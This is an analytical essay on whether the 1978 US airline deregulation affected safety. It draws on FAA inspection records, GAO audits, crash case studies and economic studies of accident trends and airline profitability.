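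A 2024 article in Regulation, Cato's own magazine, argues that the market undersupplies safety because airlines and manufacturers ignore one benefit of a good safety record, which is that it persuades people to fly instead of drive. Another Cato Institute article also considers this choice, warning that excessive safety rules could raise fares and send travellers back to driving.

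## The case that government inspection decided the outcome

A third position is that price competition does little harm as long as safety inspection grows with the industry, and that in the United States inspection did not keep up. Its supporters expect airlines to look for savings everywhere, so they ask whether inspectors would notice an airline falling below the legal minimum. They disagree about why FAA inspectors often failed to notice.

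Moses and Savage (1988) blame contradictory government policies in *Transportation Deregulation and Safety*, their summary of the Northwestern conference. Deregulation greatly increased air travel, as Congress had hoped, but the government did not add the inspectors, air traffic controllers and airport capacity needed for the extra flights. If accidents rose, they write, Congress and the Department of Transportation would have to bear "a heavy measure of blame."

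The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also faulted the FAA rather than deregulation. In *Aviation Safety*, GAO associate director McLure (1987) told a Senate committee that the FAA had not always coped well with changes in the industry. But McLure saw no need for "re-regulation", because the FAA could already limit traffic, set whatever operating rules it thought necessary and, within its budget, hire more staff.

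Mary Schiavo, a former inspector general of the Department of Transportation, thought the FAA was too close to the airlines. According to Savage's summary of her 1997 book, she blamed the agency's legal duty to promote aviation as well as police it. Congress removed the duty to promote aviation after the ValuJet crash of 1996. If Schiavo is right, hiring more inspectors would not be enough, because the FAA might still be reluctant to act on what they found.

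### Fewer inspectors for each airline

Savage reports that the number of large jet airlines rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985, while the number of inspectors per airline fell from 4 to 1.5. The FAA had to certify all the new airlines, and it later admitted that routine inspection was "mostly left undone" as a result.

That ratio implies about 240 inspectors in 1978 and 222 in 1985. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1987) gives much higher figures for authorised positions. In its table, air carrier inspectors mainly cover large aircraft under Part 121, and general aviation inspectors cover Part 135 commuter airlines along with private and corporate planes.

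| Fiscal year | Air carrier inspectors | General aviation inspectors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 605 | 975 | 1,580 |
| 1981 | 674 | 1,074 | 1,748 |
| 1983 | 569 | 925 | 1,494 |
| 1985 | 674 | 936 | 1,610 |
| 1987 (planned) | 825 | 1,150 | 1,975 |

Dividing GAO's count of air carrier inspector positions by Savage's count of jet airlines gives about 10 positions per airline in 1978 and 4.6 in 1985. Savage reports lower figures, 4 and 1.5, but the ratio more than halves either way. The decline is smaller per aircraft because most new airlines were small. Scheduled airlines flew about 3,640 aircraft in 1978 and 4,470 in 1985, and total inspector positions per aircraft fell by about 17 percent. The number of airlines is the better guide to the FAA's certification work, but how much flying and maintenance it had to watch is better measured by the number of aircraft.

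The FAA added inspectors until 1981, then cut their number by about 15 percent in two years to meet budget targets. The cuts were therefore a separate decision from deregulation. The agency lacked the staffing standards it needed to give the yearly advice on inspector numbers that the 1978 Act required. It had thrown out its 1975 standards as unrealistic soon after issuing them, and it did not replace them until 1985. In November 1983 the head of the FAA planned to cut another 77 positions, but the Secretary of Transportation reversed that plan three months later.

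### What inspectors did with their time

The FAA's 1977 guidelines ranked inspecting existing airlines above certifying new ones. Local managers often put certification first, partly because airlines pressed them for approvals. At five district offices in 1985, GAO found that inspectors spent about 80 percent of their time on certification and other non-inspection work.

FAA headquarters could not see this happening because the agency had no central record of inspections until October 1984. To find out how often the FAA had inspected 92 airlines in one year, GAO staff had to read more than 12,000 reports. Inspectors had carried out only about half of the inspections of the 28 types that the FAA later called critical, and none of the 92 airlines had received all 28 types. For 54 of the airlines, nobody had inspected the electronics work at the main maintenance base.

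One of GAO's case studies concerns South Pacific Island Airways, based in Honolulu. The FAA inspector responsible for its maintenance also oversaw two other large airlines and was helping to certify a new one. In May 1984 FAA staff recommended suspending the airline immediately, but the agency took five months to issue an emergency order revoking its certificate. The agency's lawyer said the first inspection report did not contain enough evidence. Meanwhile, the airline kept carrying civilian and military passengers. GAO picked this airline and three others because they had known safety problems, so the cases illustrate how inspection failed but can't be used to estimate how often it did.

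### The special inspections of 1984

Under pressure from Congress, the FAA ran a special programme, the National Air Transportation Inspection, between March and June 1984. Its inspectors checked 327 airlines and then examined 43 of them in depth. They found 1,361 problems at the 43, and an FAA task force attributed about two thirds of these to inadequate routine surveillance. The agency grounded aircraft, restricted flying, or suspended or revoked certificates at 11 airlines. Another five voluntarily withdrew pilots or stopped flying.

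Those 16 airlines were about 5 percent of the total, which suggests that serious trouble was limited to a small part of the industry. But 41 percent of the inspection reports gave little or no detail about what the inspector had found, so a clean result was weak evidence that an airline had no serious problems.

The programme also found that deficient airlines tended to contract out much of their maintenance or training, to be expanding quickly, to have financial or labour troubles, or to have managers whose skills and outlook did not suit safe operation. Deregulation made rapid expansion and financial trouble more common, which supports the argument that a competitive industry needs more inspection. The FAA's new rules of October 1985 made no allowance for these warning signs and usually required one inspection of each critical type per year, whatever the airline's size or record. GAO urged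 the agency to concentrate on airlines that showed the signs.

Large fines followed. American Airlines agreed to pay $1.5 million in 1985, and Eastern Air Lines $9.5 million in 1987. The FAA also began hiring more than 700 inspectors, some to fill new positions and others to replace people who had left. It expected each to need two to four years of training and experience to become fully effective, so inspection recovered more slowly than staffing did.

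Congress created the Aviation Safety Commission in 1986, and many members expected it to confirm that deregulation had harmed safety. It reported in 1988 that flying had never been safer. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Two Cheers for the Aviation Safety Commission* (1988), the accident rate for jet airlines was 55 percent lower in the nine years after deregulation than in the nine years before, and the rate of accidents due to equipment failure was 67 percent lower. The second figure counts against the view that inspection decided the outcome, because the FAA was neglecting maintenance inspections for much of that period. Better aircraft may have more than made up for the neglected inspections.

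The Commission nevertheless thought the FAA was the main threat to safety, because the agency was too bureaucratic for a fast-changing industry. The Commission proposed an independent authority funded by user fees, with a separate safety director who would have the final say over safety rules. Congress did not adopt the plan, and the FAA remains part of the Department of Transportation.

### Eastern Air Lines

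In 1983 an Eastern Lockheed L-1011 lost engine power near Miami, dropped nearly 9,000 feet and nearly came down in the sea. Mechanics had left out the O-ring seals that keep oil in the engines. According to GAO, FAA inspectors had known about this problem at Eastern since September 1981. The FAA approved new maintenance procedures in December 1981 but did not check whether Eastern followed them or whether they worked. The NTSB counted nine further incidents and concluded that the FAA's inaction was partly to blame for the near-crash.

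A more serious case followed in July 1990, when a federal grand jury in Brooklyn indicted Eastern and several of its maintenance managers for falsifying records. Prosecutors alleged that in the second half of the 1980s, managers under pressure to keep planes on schedule had signed for maintenance that nobody had done. Eastern was already in bankruptcy and stopped flying in January 1991. The company pleaded guilty to some of the charges and agreed to pay a $3.5 million fine.

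Eastern's losses and bitter labour disputes fit the critics' account of how competition erodes safety. The case also shows the limits of inspection. An inspector cannot tell from a falsified record that a repair was not done, so someone has to watch the work or an employee has to report the fraud. Much of the alleged conduct occurred after the FAA stepped up its inspections, and the risk of large fines evidently did not deter the managers.

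### Alaska Airlines Flight 261

On 31 January 2000 an Alaska Airlines MD-83 crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. The pilots had lost control of the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that keeps the plane level. A screw turning inside a nut moves the stabiliser up and down. The nut's threads had worn away, and the NTSB concluded that the airline's mechanics had not greased them enough.

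The NTSB also examined Alaska's maintenance schedule. In 1987 the airline greased the screw every 500 flight hours. By 1996 it did so every eight months, or about every 2,550 flight hours, so one missed or careless greasing left the threads unprotected for about five times as long. Alaska had also lengthened the interval between wear checks, from 5,000 flight hours in 1985 to 30 months, or about 9,550 flight hours, in 1996. Mechanics last checked the plane for wear in September 1997, and the next check was not due until March 2000. At the rate the plane was flying, the old schedule would have required another check before the crash.

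The FAA had approved the longer intervals, and the NTSB listed both the extensions and the approvals as contributing causes. It also faulted the aircraft's design, which had no backup if the threads failed. A larger inspection force would not have prevented the crash if inspectors had approved the same schedule, so the case supports Schiavo's doubts about the FAA's judgement more than it supports complaints about staff numbers. Critics of competition can point out that longer intervals save money, but an airline protected from competition might also have wanted them because they keep planes in service.

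### Why accidents did not rise

Savage believes that government inspection from 1978 to 1984 was "clearly out of line with the needs of the market". If inspection decided the outcome, accidents should have become more frequent in the early 1980s or soon after, but he finds nothing unusual in the overall accident data for 1978 to 1984.

GAO lists several crashes in which the NTSB considered weak FAA inspection a contributing factor, including an Air Illinois crash in 1983 that killed ten people and a Vieques Air Link crash in 1984 that killed nine. At the Northwestern conference, John Lauber of the NTSB argued that proper surveillance of pilot training might have prevented the Air Florida crash of 1982 and four commuter airline accidents. These judgements are good evidence that poor inspection sometimes contributed to deaths. But investigators look for such failures after a crash, and the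 FAA also neglected many airlines that never had a crash.

Luck is one possible explanation for the steady national figures. If large airlines normally have three fatal accidents a year, which is roughly what Savage's figures for the mid-1990s imply, two years of poor inspection that raised the risk by half would increase the expected number from six to nine. Even then, there would be about a one in five chance of six or fewer accidents. If the same increase lasted all seven years from 1978 to 1984, there would be less than a 5 percent chance of the total being no higher than normal. The record is therefore fairly good evidence against a large, lasting increase in risk, but not against a short or small one. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Flying is still safe, panel chief asserts*, the Commission's chairman, Jack Albertine, called it "a very tough question" whether the system was becoming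 less safe when so few people died.

Another explanation is that airlines were using up a "stock" of safety, as critics at the Northwestern conference thought. Moses and Savage say this stock also has a public share, which includes airports, air traffic control and collision-avoidance equipment. If the stock wore down slowly, the early 1980s were too soon to look for extra accidents.

Supporters of this theory wanted to judge safety by early warning signs. They favoured the number of near-collisions in the air, but the reports were unreliable. Under one reporting system, an airline pilot at fault was guaranteed immunity only for the first such report in five years, and controllers had no immunity. The Commission also noted that near-collisions were rising in the FAA's figures but falling in those of NASA, which ran a separate reporting system. Moses and Savage concluded in 1988 that they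 could neither accept nor reject the theory.

If airlines were merely lucky while inspection was weak, the danger should have passed once inspection improved, but if they were relying on past investment in safety, accidents should have risen later. No such rise followed, but this does not settle which explanation is right, because the FAA was rebuilding its inspection force from 1984 and airlines had time to fix any problems. Inspection may also matter less than its advocates think, and most airlines may have kept up their standards for their own reasons. The evidence that weak inspection let some bad airlines keep flying is stronger than the evidence that it determined the industry's accident rate.

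### Inspection since then

The complaints of the 1980s have persisted. Savage notes a list of 31 GAO reports from between 1985 and 1996 that were critical of FAA inspection. The agency introduced a new model for assigning inspectors in 2009, but Safety+Health's *FAA should improve safety inspector staffing methods, OIG says* reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general found its data incomplete, inaccurate and outdated.

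In February 2026 the inspector general's office published an audit of how the FAA oversees maintenance at United Airlines. Behm (2026) told a House subcommittee the following month, in *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities*, that 33 percent of inspector positions at the FAA office responsible for United were vacant. The FAA sometimes made up for shortages by using virtual inspections for conditions that an inspector would normally need to see in person. It then fed the results into the models it uses to decide where to inspect next, and these models don't account for the extra uncertainty of virtual inspections.

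More money would solve some of these problems. Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources ‘Insufficient’ to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026) reports that the auditors also criticised the travel budget. But a July 2025 audit described management failures at the FAA office that oversees SkyWest, a large regional airline. Behm said that the office's inspectors did not always follow FAA guidance when handling violations, which could leave the airline unsure how serious a risk was. Turnover among the office's managers had also delayed efforts to correct problems.

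The FAA's safety workforce is much larger than it was in the 1980s. The FAA's *2026 AVS Workforce Plan* (2026) lists 7,477 aviation safety staff in January 2026, and its percentages imply that roughly 4,700 were inspectors and engineers. That is more than twice the 1,975 inspector positions planned for 1987, although the 1987 figure excludes engineers. But the office responsible for a particular airline can still be short of staff, as the United audit found. According to Newsday, the FAA accepted most of the audit's recommendations and said it was taking steps to address them by the end of 2026.

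## Did the accident trend change after 1978?

Airline accidents were becoming rarer long before 1978, so a lower accident rate after deregulation does not show that the Act was harmless. Economists therefore ask whether accident rates departed from their earlier trend, not just whether they fell. Moses and Savage calculate that large airlines had 36 percent fewer accidents per departure in 1979–87 than in 1970–78. Rose (1987), in *Financial Influences on Airline Safety*, estimates that the rate fell by 6.4 percent a year over the long run. At that pace, it would have fallen by about 45 percent over the nine years between the midpoints of those periods.

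### Two tests for a break

Rose's main test is a regression, which finds the line that best fits the yearly figures:

ln(accident rate) = a + b × year + c × D

- **ln** is the natural logarithm, which turns a steady percentage fall into a straight line.
- **b** is the trend, or roughly the percentage change in the accident rate each year.
- **D** is 0 in the years before deregulation and 1 from 1978 onwards.
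- **c** measures how far the rate moved above or below the trend after deregulation. If c were 0.2, for example, the rate would be about 22 percent above trend.

Rose applied this to large scheduled airlines from 1955 to 1986. After 1978, their accidents per departure were slightly below trend, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance. The total number of accidents, not adjusted for the growth in flights, was about 30 percent below trend, a statistically significant gap. The number of fatal accidents was also below trend, but not significantly.

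In the other test, Rose estimated the trend from 1955 to 1977 alone and projected it forward. Accident rates after deregulation were close to the projected line or a little below it.

The two tests can disagree because the regression also uses the years after 1978 to estimate the trend. A long slowdown can therefore flatten the whole trend line and look smaller than it was. The projection avoids this problem, but it assumes the old pace of improvement would have continued indefinitely.

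Four years later, in a review of the research, Rose added data up to 1990 and again found no significant break. She got the same result when she replaced D with the number of years since deregulation, which would pick up a gradual change instead of a sudden jump. Accident rates in 1987–90 were slightly above the projected trend. Rose thought four years were too few to tell a real increase from chance, and doubted that deregulation would cause an increase that took ten years to appear.

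Other economists used deaths instead of accidents. Savage reports that Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler (1990) ran a similar regression on deaths per passenger mile and found no break either. McKenzie and Shughart also found no effect on deaths from 1972 to 1986. They first estimated that deregulation increased air travel by an average of 11.4 percent a year, then looked for extra deaths caused by the additional flying or by deregulation itself. They also allowed for the long-term trend and the numbers of air traffic controllers and safety inspectors, so they were estimating many effects from only 15 yearly figures.

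### Accidents level off

Savage repeated the regressions of Rose and of Kanafani and Keeler with data up to 1996, and they still showed no break. He also projected the 1960–78 trends forward. Accidents per departure stopped falling around the time of deregulation and were well above their projected trend, but deaths per passenger mile stayed close to theirs until the mid-1990s. The table gives his estimates of the average yearly change for large airlines.

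| Decade | Accidents per departure | Fatal accidents per departure | Deaths per passenger mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | −5.6% | −3.9% | −14.1% |
| 1970s | −8.2% | −7.9% | −7.4% |
| 1980s | −2.1% | +0.6% | −16.4% |
| 1990s (to 1996) | +0.8% | −13.4% | +32.8% |

Five crashes between 1994 and 1996 killed everyone or almost everyone on board, and they distort the last two figures for deaths. Across the 1980s and 1990s, deaths per passenger mile fell by an average of 4.3 percent a year.

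Longer trips partly explain why deaths per mile fell while accidents per departure did not. Deaths per mile fell by about half from 1980 to the mid-1990s, but longer trips alone would have cut them by only one sixth. The rest, a drop of roughly 40 percent in deaths per passenger boarded, must have come mostly from accidents becoming less deadly. Savage notes that the average accident killed 80 percent of the passengers aboard in the 1950s and less than 40 percent by the mid-1990s.

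Different starting dates probably explain much of the disagreement between Savage's projection and the regressions. Accidents per departure fell by only 0.4 percent a year in the 1950s, so a trend that includes part of that decade falls more slowly than one that starts in 1960. Staying on the 1960–78 trend would also have required very large further improvements. If the accident rate had kept falling by 7 percent a year, about the average for the 1960s and 1970s, the 1996 rate would have been little more than a quarter of the 1978 rate.

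Savage attributes the earlier gains to technology, mainly the arrival of jets and better air traffic control. Neither changed much between 1980 and 1996. Boeing 727s and DC-9s were still the backbone of the domestic fleet, and controllers used the same equipment. He argues that deregulation could be blamed for the levelling off only if it had held technology back, which he considers "a stretch". The existing jets were so successful that airlines might have kept them under any system, and people in the industry were still debating whether the newer jets, which pilots control through computers, were safer. The FAA's attempts to modernise air traffic control were going badly, but Savage doubts that continued regulation would have helped. If anything, the growth in traffic brought in more tax revenue to pay for modernisation.

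If the Civil Aeronautics Board had survived, its fare rules, which favoured new aircraft, might have brought newer planes into service sooner. This would have made flying much safer only if the newer planes were much safer than the ones they replaced, as the first jets were compared with propeller airliners.

### What caused the accidents

If airlines had skimped on maintenance, equipment failures should have caused more accidents. Oster and Zorn (1987), in *Deregulation's Impact On Airline Safety*, tested this by sorting accidents according to what set them off. They used NTSB summaries of accidents on domestic scheduled flights. The table shows their results for airlines that held CAB route certificates before deregulation.

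| Cause | Accidents per million departures, 1970–78 | 1979–85 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment failure | 1.49 | 0.43 | −71% |
| Seatbelt not fastened | 1.49 | 0.68 | −54% |
| Weather | 0.82 | 0.33 | −60% |
| Pilot error | 0.54 | 0.21 | −61% |
| Air traffic control | 0.26 | 0.11 | −58% |
| Ground crew error | 0.23 | 0.11 | −52% |
| Private aircraft in the area | 0.10 | 0.04 | −60% |
| Other | 0.39 | 0.50 | +28% |
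| All accidents | 5.28 | 2.42 | −54% |

At Rose's long-run pace, the total would have fallen by about 40 percent between these two periods, so these airlines improved faster than the trend. The table excludes new airlines, and Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins argue that the industry as a whole would have improved more without them.

Accidents caused by weather or by passengers ignoring the seatbelt sign make a useful comparison, because deregulation could hardly have affected them. They fell by 56 percent. Accidents caused by equipment failure, pilot error and ground crew error, which airlines can do more to prevent, fell by 67 percent. If airlines had made widespread cuts in maintenance and training, this second group should have fallen by less than the first.

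Sorting the accidents by cause took some judgement because most had several causes. Oster and Zorn usually blamed the weather even if a pilot could have avoided the accident by reacting perfectly. They counted an accident as pilot error only if the mistake seemed undeniable, such as landing without lowering the wheels. They also put nine accidents from 1984 and 1985 under "other" because the NTSB had not yet published its findings, which may explain the increase in that row. But Rose notes that Morrison and Winston reached broadly similar conclusions about fatal accidents using the NTSB's own list of causes.

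The fall in equipment failures is harder to interpret because Oster and Zorn did not try to separate failures that better maintenance would have prevented from other failures. More reliable aircraft could therefore account for much of the fall. The figures are strong evidence against a large industry-wide decline in maintenance, but not against a small one.

Kennet (1993) studied the histories of 42 jet engines in *Did Deregulation Affect Aircraft Engine Maintenance?* and found that airlines went longer between major overhauls after deregulation. The difference remained significant when he allowed for other influences on the timing, but in-flight shutdowns did not increase. He suggests that airlines had learned to time overhauls better, and perhaps did better work at each one because they spent less effort on minor problems in between.

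In *A structural model of aircraft engine maintenance* (1994), Kennet used the same 42 histories to study how airlines decided when to overhaul an engine. He assumed that an airline overhauls an engine once continuing to fly it, with the growing risk of failure, would cost more than the overhaul. This model fits the histories after deregulation but not before. Under the CAB, airlines apparently did not time overhauls to minimise costs, which supports the defenders' view that some of the maintenance airlines later dropped was wasteful.

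An airline that minimises its own costs may still take too much risk if it expects to avoid part of the cost of a crash. Kennet could also easily have missed a modest increase in shutdowns because the study covered so few engines.

### How large an effect could go unnoticed

Fatal accidents are so rare that even a serious increase in risk could escape notice. Suppose that large airlines would have had 30 fatal accidents in a decade without deregulation, which is realistic because McKenzie reports an average of 3.8 a year from 1978 to 1990. If deregulation raised the risk by 20 percent, the expected number would be 36. But the number of rare events varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about the square root of the expected number. Here that is 5.5, so six extra accidents are only about one standard deviation. Even if deregulation had no effect, there would be about a one in six chance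 of 36 or more accidents.

Researchers usually call an increase significant only if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 percent of the time. In this example, that would take at least 40 fatal accidents. If deregulation had raised the risk by 20 percent, a study would miss the increase about 73 percent of the time. The risk would have to rise by about 50 percent for a study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Real studies are less likely to detect an increase, because researchers have to estimate how many accidents to expect without deregulation.

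An increase in fatal accidents can be too small to detect and still mean many more deaths. In McKenzie's figures, fatal accidents from 1978 to 1990 killed an average of 32 passengers each, so six more such accidents in a decade would mean about 190 more deaths.

Counting all accidents makes a change much easier to detect, which is one reason Rose prefers it. McKenzie's average of 21.6 accidents a year comes to 216 in a decade. A 20 percent rise would add 43, or almost three standard deviations. Savage's finding that the total accident rate levelled off is therefore harder to dismiss. The slowdown is probably real, and the dispute is over its cause.

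Even the total accident rate can miss some kinds of harm. Moses and Savage point out that engine shutdowns and near-collisions could become more common without leading to more accidents, and that the NTSB does not regard accident frequency as a complete measure of safety. They cite one study of injuries to airline workers, which are more common than accidents, that found no sign of harm from deregulation. Rose calls the industry-wide figures "a weak test" because they can hide differences between airlines. If a few struggling airlines became more dangerous while the rest improved, the average could look normal.

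### What would have happened without the Act

Even a clear break in 1978 would not prove that deregulation caused it. In the next few years the United States also had a recession, a controllers' strike and stricter rules for commuter airlines. Nance credited new methods of cockpit teamwork with offsetting the harm from deregulation, and Rose suggests that these methods may help to explain why accidents were below trend. The dividing date is also uncertain because fare control ended gradually. The "before" years include some competition, and the "after" years include some regulation.

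Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance*, objects that earlier studies of competition relied on a single date. He used monthly data on US airlines from 1990 to 2014 and measured how far a few large airlines dominated the market. Accidents and serious incidents tended to be fewer when the market became more concentrated, as critics of competition would expect, but this result was significant only at the 10 percent level, not the usual 5 percent. It is also little direct evidence about the 1978 Act, because airlines set their own fares throughout the period, and a market dominated by a few such airlines is quite different from one in which the government sets fares.

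Canada, Australia and the members of the European Union deregulated their airlines later, in the late 1980s and 1990s, so they could offer a better comparison. If deregulation made flying more dangerous, US accident rates should have worsened relative to theirs in the early 1980s, and the gap should have narrowed once those countries also deregulated. The comparison would be imperfect because accidents are even rarer in smaller countries and airlines everywhere buy the same aircraft. If competition in the United States changed what manufacturers built, it affected the comparison countries too.

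*Analyzing aviation safety* (Oster, Strong and Zorn, 2013) offers only indirect evidence on whether the trend changed. It reports that safety had varied little among major airlines in the developed world over the previous decade, while developing countries had much worse records. American airlines had therefore not fallen noticeably behind those of countries that deregulated ten or more years later. This makes a large, lasting effect unlikely, but a temporary one in the 1980s could have disappeared by then.

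### The record in 2025 and 2026

Accident rates have fallen a great deal since Savage's data ended, so the levelling off that Savage found did not last. Large US airlines had about one fatal accident for every 2.9 million departures in 1992–96. IATA (2026), the international airline trade association, reports one for every 5.6 million flights worldwide in 2021–25, compared with one for every 3.5 million in 2012–16. The definitions are not identical, but the average flight worldwide now appears to be safer than a flight on a large US airline was in the mid-1990s.

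The worldwide rate for all accidents in 2025 was 1.32 per million flights, according to IATA, down from 1.42 in 2024 and 3.72 in 2005. But 394 people died on board, and the year's total death toll was the highest since 2018. Two of the accidents IATA singles out were in the United States: the January collision near Washington and a cargo plane crash in Louisville, Kentucky. After the Louisville crash, the NTSB found cracks in the parts that attached an engine's mounting to the wing.

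Such accidents have renewed public doubts about American aviation. A 2026 New York Times Magazine article concluded that the foundation of the country's safety record "may be cracking". *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety* (Daleo, 2026) reports that in November the NTSB publicly accused the magazine of sensationalising and politicising tragedies. Official accident rates also omit some dangers to passengers, because the NTSB's *Statistical Reviews* include sabotage and terrorism in the number of accidents but not in the rates.

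Even if American flying did become more dangerous in the 2020s, this would be poor evidence about the effects of the 1978 Act. Rose doubted whether deregulation could explain a change that appeared after ten years, and more than 45 years have now passed. In that time airlines have replaced their fleets and staff, many have merged or closed, and the government has rewritten safety rules. Anyone who blames the Act for a recent crash would need to show how it contributed despite all these changes, and explain why the accident rate fell so far in the meantime.

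## Do airlines in financial trouble have more accidents?

Industry-wide accident rates can hide differences between airlines, so economists have also compared individual airlines to see whether those with weaker finances have more accidents. Critics of deregulation need to show both that this link exists and that deregulation weakened airlines' finances.

Devra Golbe's early study *Safety and Profits in the Airline Industry* (1986) compared 11 trunk airlines in 1963–66 and again in 1967–70. According to Rose, the more profitable airlines had slightly more accidents, but the difference could be due to chance. Accidents are so rare, and Golbe had so few airlines, that the study could easily have missed a real link, and Rose does not conclude that money has no effect on safety.

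### Rose's study of 35 airlines

Rose (1990) ran a stronger test in *Profitability and Product Quality*, using data on 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Eleven left the industry before 1986, mostly through mergers, and nine began scheduled interstate service after 1978. The average airline had 1.35 accidents a year, of which 0.165 were fatal, so her 726 yearly records include roughly 980 accidents, about 120 of them fatal.

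She compared each year's accidents with the airline's operating margin in the previous year. An accident costs an airline money in repairs, claims and lost bookings, so a low margin in the same year might result from the accident rather than cause it. Cuts in training or maintenance also take time to affect safety.

An airline's yearly accidents are small whole numbers, often zero, and ordinary regression handles such data badly. Rose used the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when the expected number is λ:

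P(n accidents) = λⁿ × e^(−λ) / n!

Suppose an airline makes 300,000 flights a year and has 3.42 accidents per million departures, the average in Rose's sample for 1981–86. It would then average about 1.03 accidents a year. By chance alone, it would have a 36 percent probability of no accidents in a given year and a 9 percent probability of three or more. One bad year is therefore weak evidence about an airline's safety, and Rose needed hundreds of yearly records to find a pattern.

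Her model lets the expected number depend on the airline's finances and the kind of flying it does:

λ = D × exp(a + b × M + other factors)

- **D** is the airline's number of departures, in thousands.
- **a** takes a different value each year, to allow for anything that affected all airlines, such as better aircraft or new rules.
- **M** is the previous year's operating margin, written as a fraction, so 5 percent is 0.05.
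- **b** is roughly the percentage change in the accident rate for each percentage point of margin.

The other factors are the average length of the airline's flights, its accumulated experience, the share of its flights that were international and whether it was based in Alaska. Airlines based in Alaska had about three and a half times the accident rate of comparable airlines elsewhere, so leaving out location could have distorted the result.

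Rose estimated b at −0.969, with a standard error of 0.537. An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in her sample, would therefore have 7.4 percent fewer accidents the next year. At the average rate for 1981–86, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. An airline making 300,000 flights a year would have one fewer accident about every 13 years.

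The estimate is imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 14 percent fewer accidents to slightly more, and the estimate is significant at the 10 percent level but not at the usual 5 percent. The estimated effect on fatal accidents was larger and statistically significant. In her later review, Rose put the reduction from a margin 5 points higher at more than 15 percent for fatal accidents and about 5 percent for all accidents.

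### Good managers or good years?

Some airlines may have good managers who both make money and run safe operations. Profitable airlines would then have fewer accidents even if money had no effect on safety.

Rose tested this explanation with airline fixed effects, which allow each airline its own average accident rate. This let her check whether an airline had more accidents than its own average after years in which it earned less than usual. If lasting differences between managers explained the link, the estimated link should have shrunk or disappeared. Instead, it became larger and more precise.

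This is the best evidence in the study that financial trouble itself makes an airline less safe. But fixed effects remove only the differences between airlines that stay constant over time. An airline might replace good managers with bad ones, or enter a long labour dispute, and become both poorer and less safe as a result.

### Why size matters

Rose also estimated the effect separately for small, medium and large airlines. The table converts her estimates into the change in accidents or reported incidents that goes with a margin 5 percentage points higher. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5 percent level.

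| Average flights a year | Accidents, comparing different airlines | Accidents, comparing each airline with itself | Reported incidents, 1981–86, comparing each airline with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75,000 (15 airlines) | −11% | −13%* | −19%* |
| 75,000 to 225,000 (14 airlines) | −4% | −9%* | −13%* |
| Over 225,000 (6 airlines) | 0% | −3% | +4%* |

Rose suggests several reasons why profits might matter less to safety at the largest airlines. They can borrow more easily in a bad year. Because they fly so much, their accident records are a more reliable measure of their true risk, which makes a decline in safety harder to hide. The FAA may also watch them more closely. If so, the lack of a link between profits and accidents at large airlines could mean that inspection works. However, Eastern Air Lines, which later pleaded guilty to charges over falsified maintenance records, was one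 of the six.

The six large airlines may also have been too few, and too similar in profitability, for Rose to detect an effect. In 1981–86 their margins varied only about 60 percent as much as those of the small airlines. In the accident data, the differences between the size groups were small enough to be due to chance.

Even the "small" airlines in this study were fairly large companies, such as Air Florida and Midway. Rose left out commuter airlines because she had no reliable financial data for them. The NTSB had suggested in 1972 that safety depended closely on finances at commuter airlines and air taxis, but not at the large airlines that the CAB then regulated.

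### Incidents and who reports them

Rose's sample had about 87 reported incidents per million departures in 1981–86, compared with about three accidents. Because incidents were so much more common, she could measure the effect of profits on them much more precisely, even with only 26 airlines and six years of data. The differences between small, medium and large airlines were highly significant for incidents, though they had been uncertain for accidents.

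But the number of reported incidents depends on airlines' honesty as well as their safety. A careful airline may report more of its incidents than a careless one. International flights had only 1 to 5 percent as many reported incidents as Rose's model predicted for similar domestic flights, and she suspects that airlines failed to report many that happened abroad.

Rose argues that this bias probably makes her result for small and medium airlines too weak. If struggling airlines report fewer of their incidents, they look safer than they are, yet they still had more reported incidents. The same bias could explain the odd result for the largest airlines, where higher profits went with more reported incidents, because the profitable ones might have reported more carefully. Khadivar, in a 2025 study, also uses accidents instead of incidents, arguing that they better reflect the safety of the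 airline itself and not of the whole air traffic system.

### Most of the data come from before 1978

About two thirds of the years in Rose's accident study fall before deregulation. When she separately analysed ten years before and ten years after it, higher profits went with fewer accidents in both periods. But the standard errors doubled, so neither result was conclusive, and she found no significant difference between the periods.

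The study therefore does not show that deregulation created the link or made it stronger. The link may well have existed under the CAB, when airlines could also have bad years. If low profits cause accidents, the CAB may have improved safety somewhat by giving profitable routes to weak airlines.

William Evans (1989) studied about 100 airlines from 1970 to 1987, a period more evenly divided by the 1978 Act. Rose reports that his estimate was almost identical to hers, though less precise. He used the current year's margin instead of the previous year's, so accidents could have caused some of the low profits in his data.

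### Later studies disagree

Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, extended the data to 2002 and again found that less profitable airlines had more accidents, especially among smaller airlines. They also reported that accidents per departure had been increasing since 1978, whereas Savage found them roughly level until 1996. Some of this difference may be because many commuter airlines moved into Part 121 in 1997, which changed which airlines the official figures cover.

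Noronha and Singal (2004) used bond ratings instead of profits. A rating reflects whether analysts expect a company to repay its debts, while profits describe its past performance. For US airlines from 1983 to 1998, they compared each airline's rating with its accidents and incidents in the following months. Groff (2008), in *Oversight of Air Carriers Experiencing Financial Difficulty*, a research report for the NTSB, says that a difference of one letter grade was associated with a difference of about 10 percent in risk.

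Only the largest airlines issue bonds, so this result conflicts with Rose's finding that finances mattered little to safety at such airlines. Bond ratings may be a better measure of financial health than one year's profit. But analysts also consider how well a company is run, so good management could explain part of the result.

Dionne, Gagné and colleagues (1997), in *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety*, analysed how Canadian airlines' debts and profits related to their accidents from 1976 to 1987. Later writers contradict each other about the result for profits. Groff reports that the study found more accidents among more profitable small airlines, the opposite of what Rose found. Pérez-Granja, Pérez-Sánchez and Pérez-Rodríguez (2024), in *Assessing economic performance and aviation accidents*, report that it found fewer. Both report that airlines that spent more on maintenance were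 safer. Critics argue that airlines cut safety spending under pressure, so the maintenance finding bears more directly on their case than any finding about profits.

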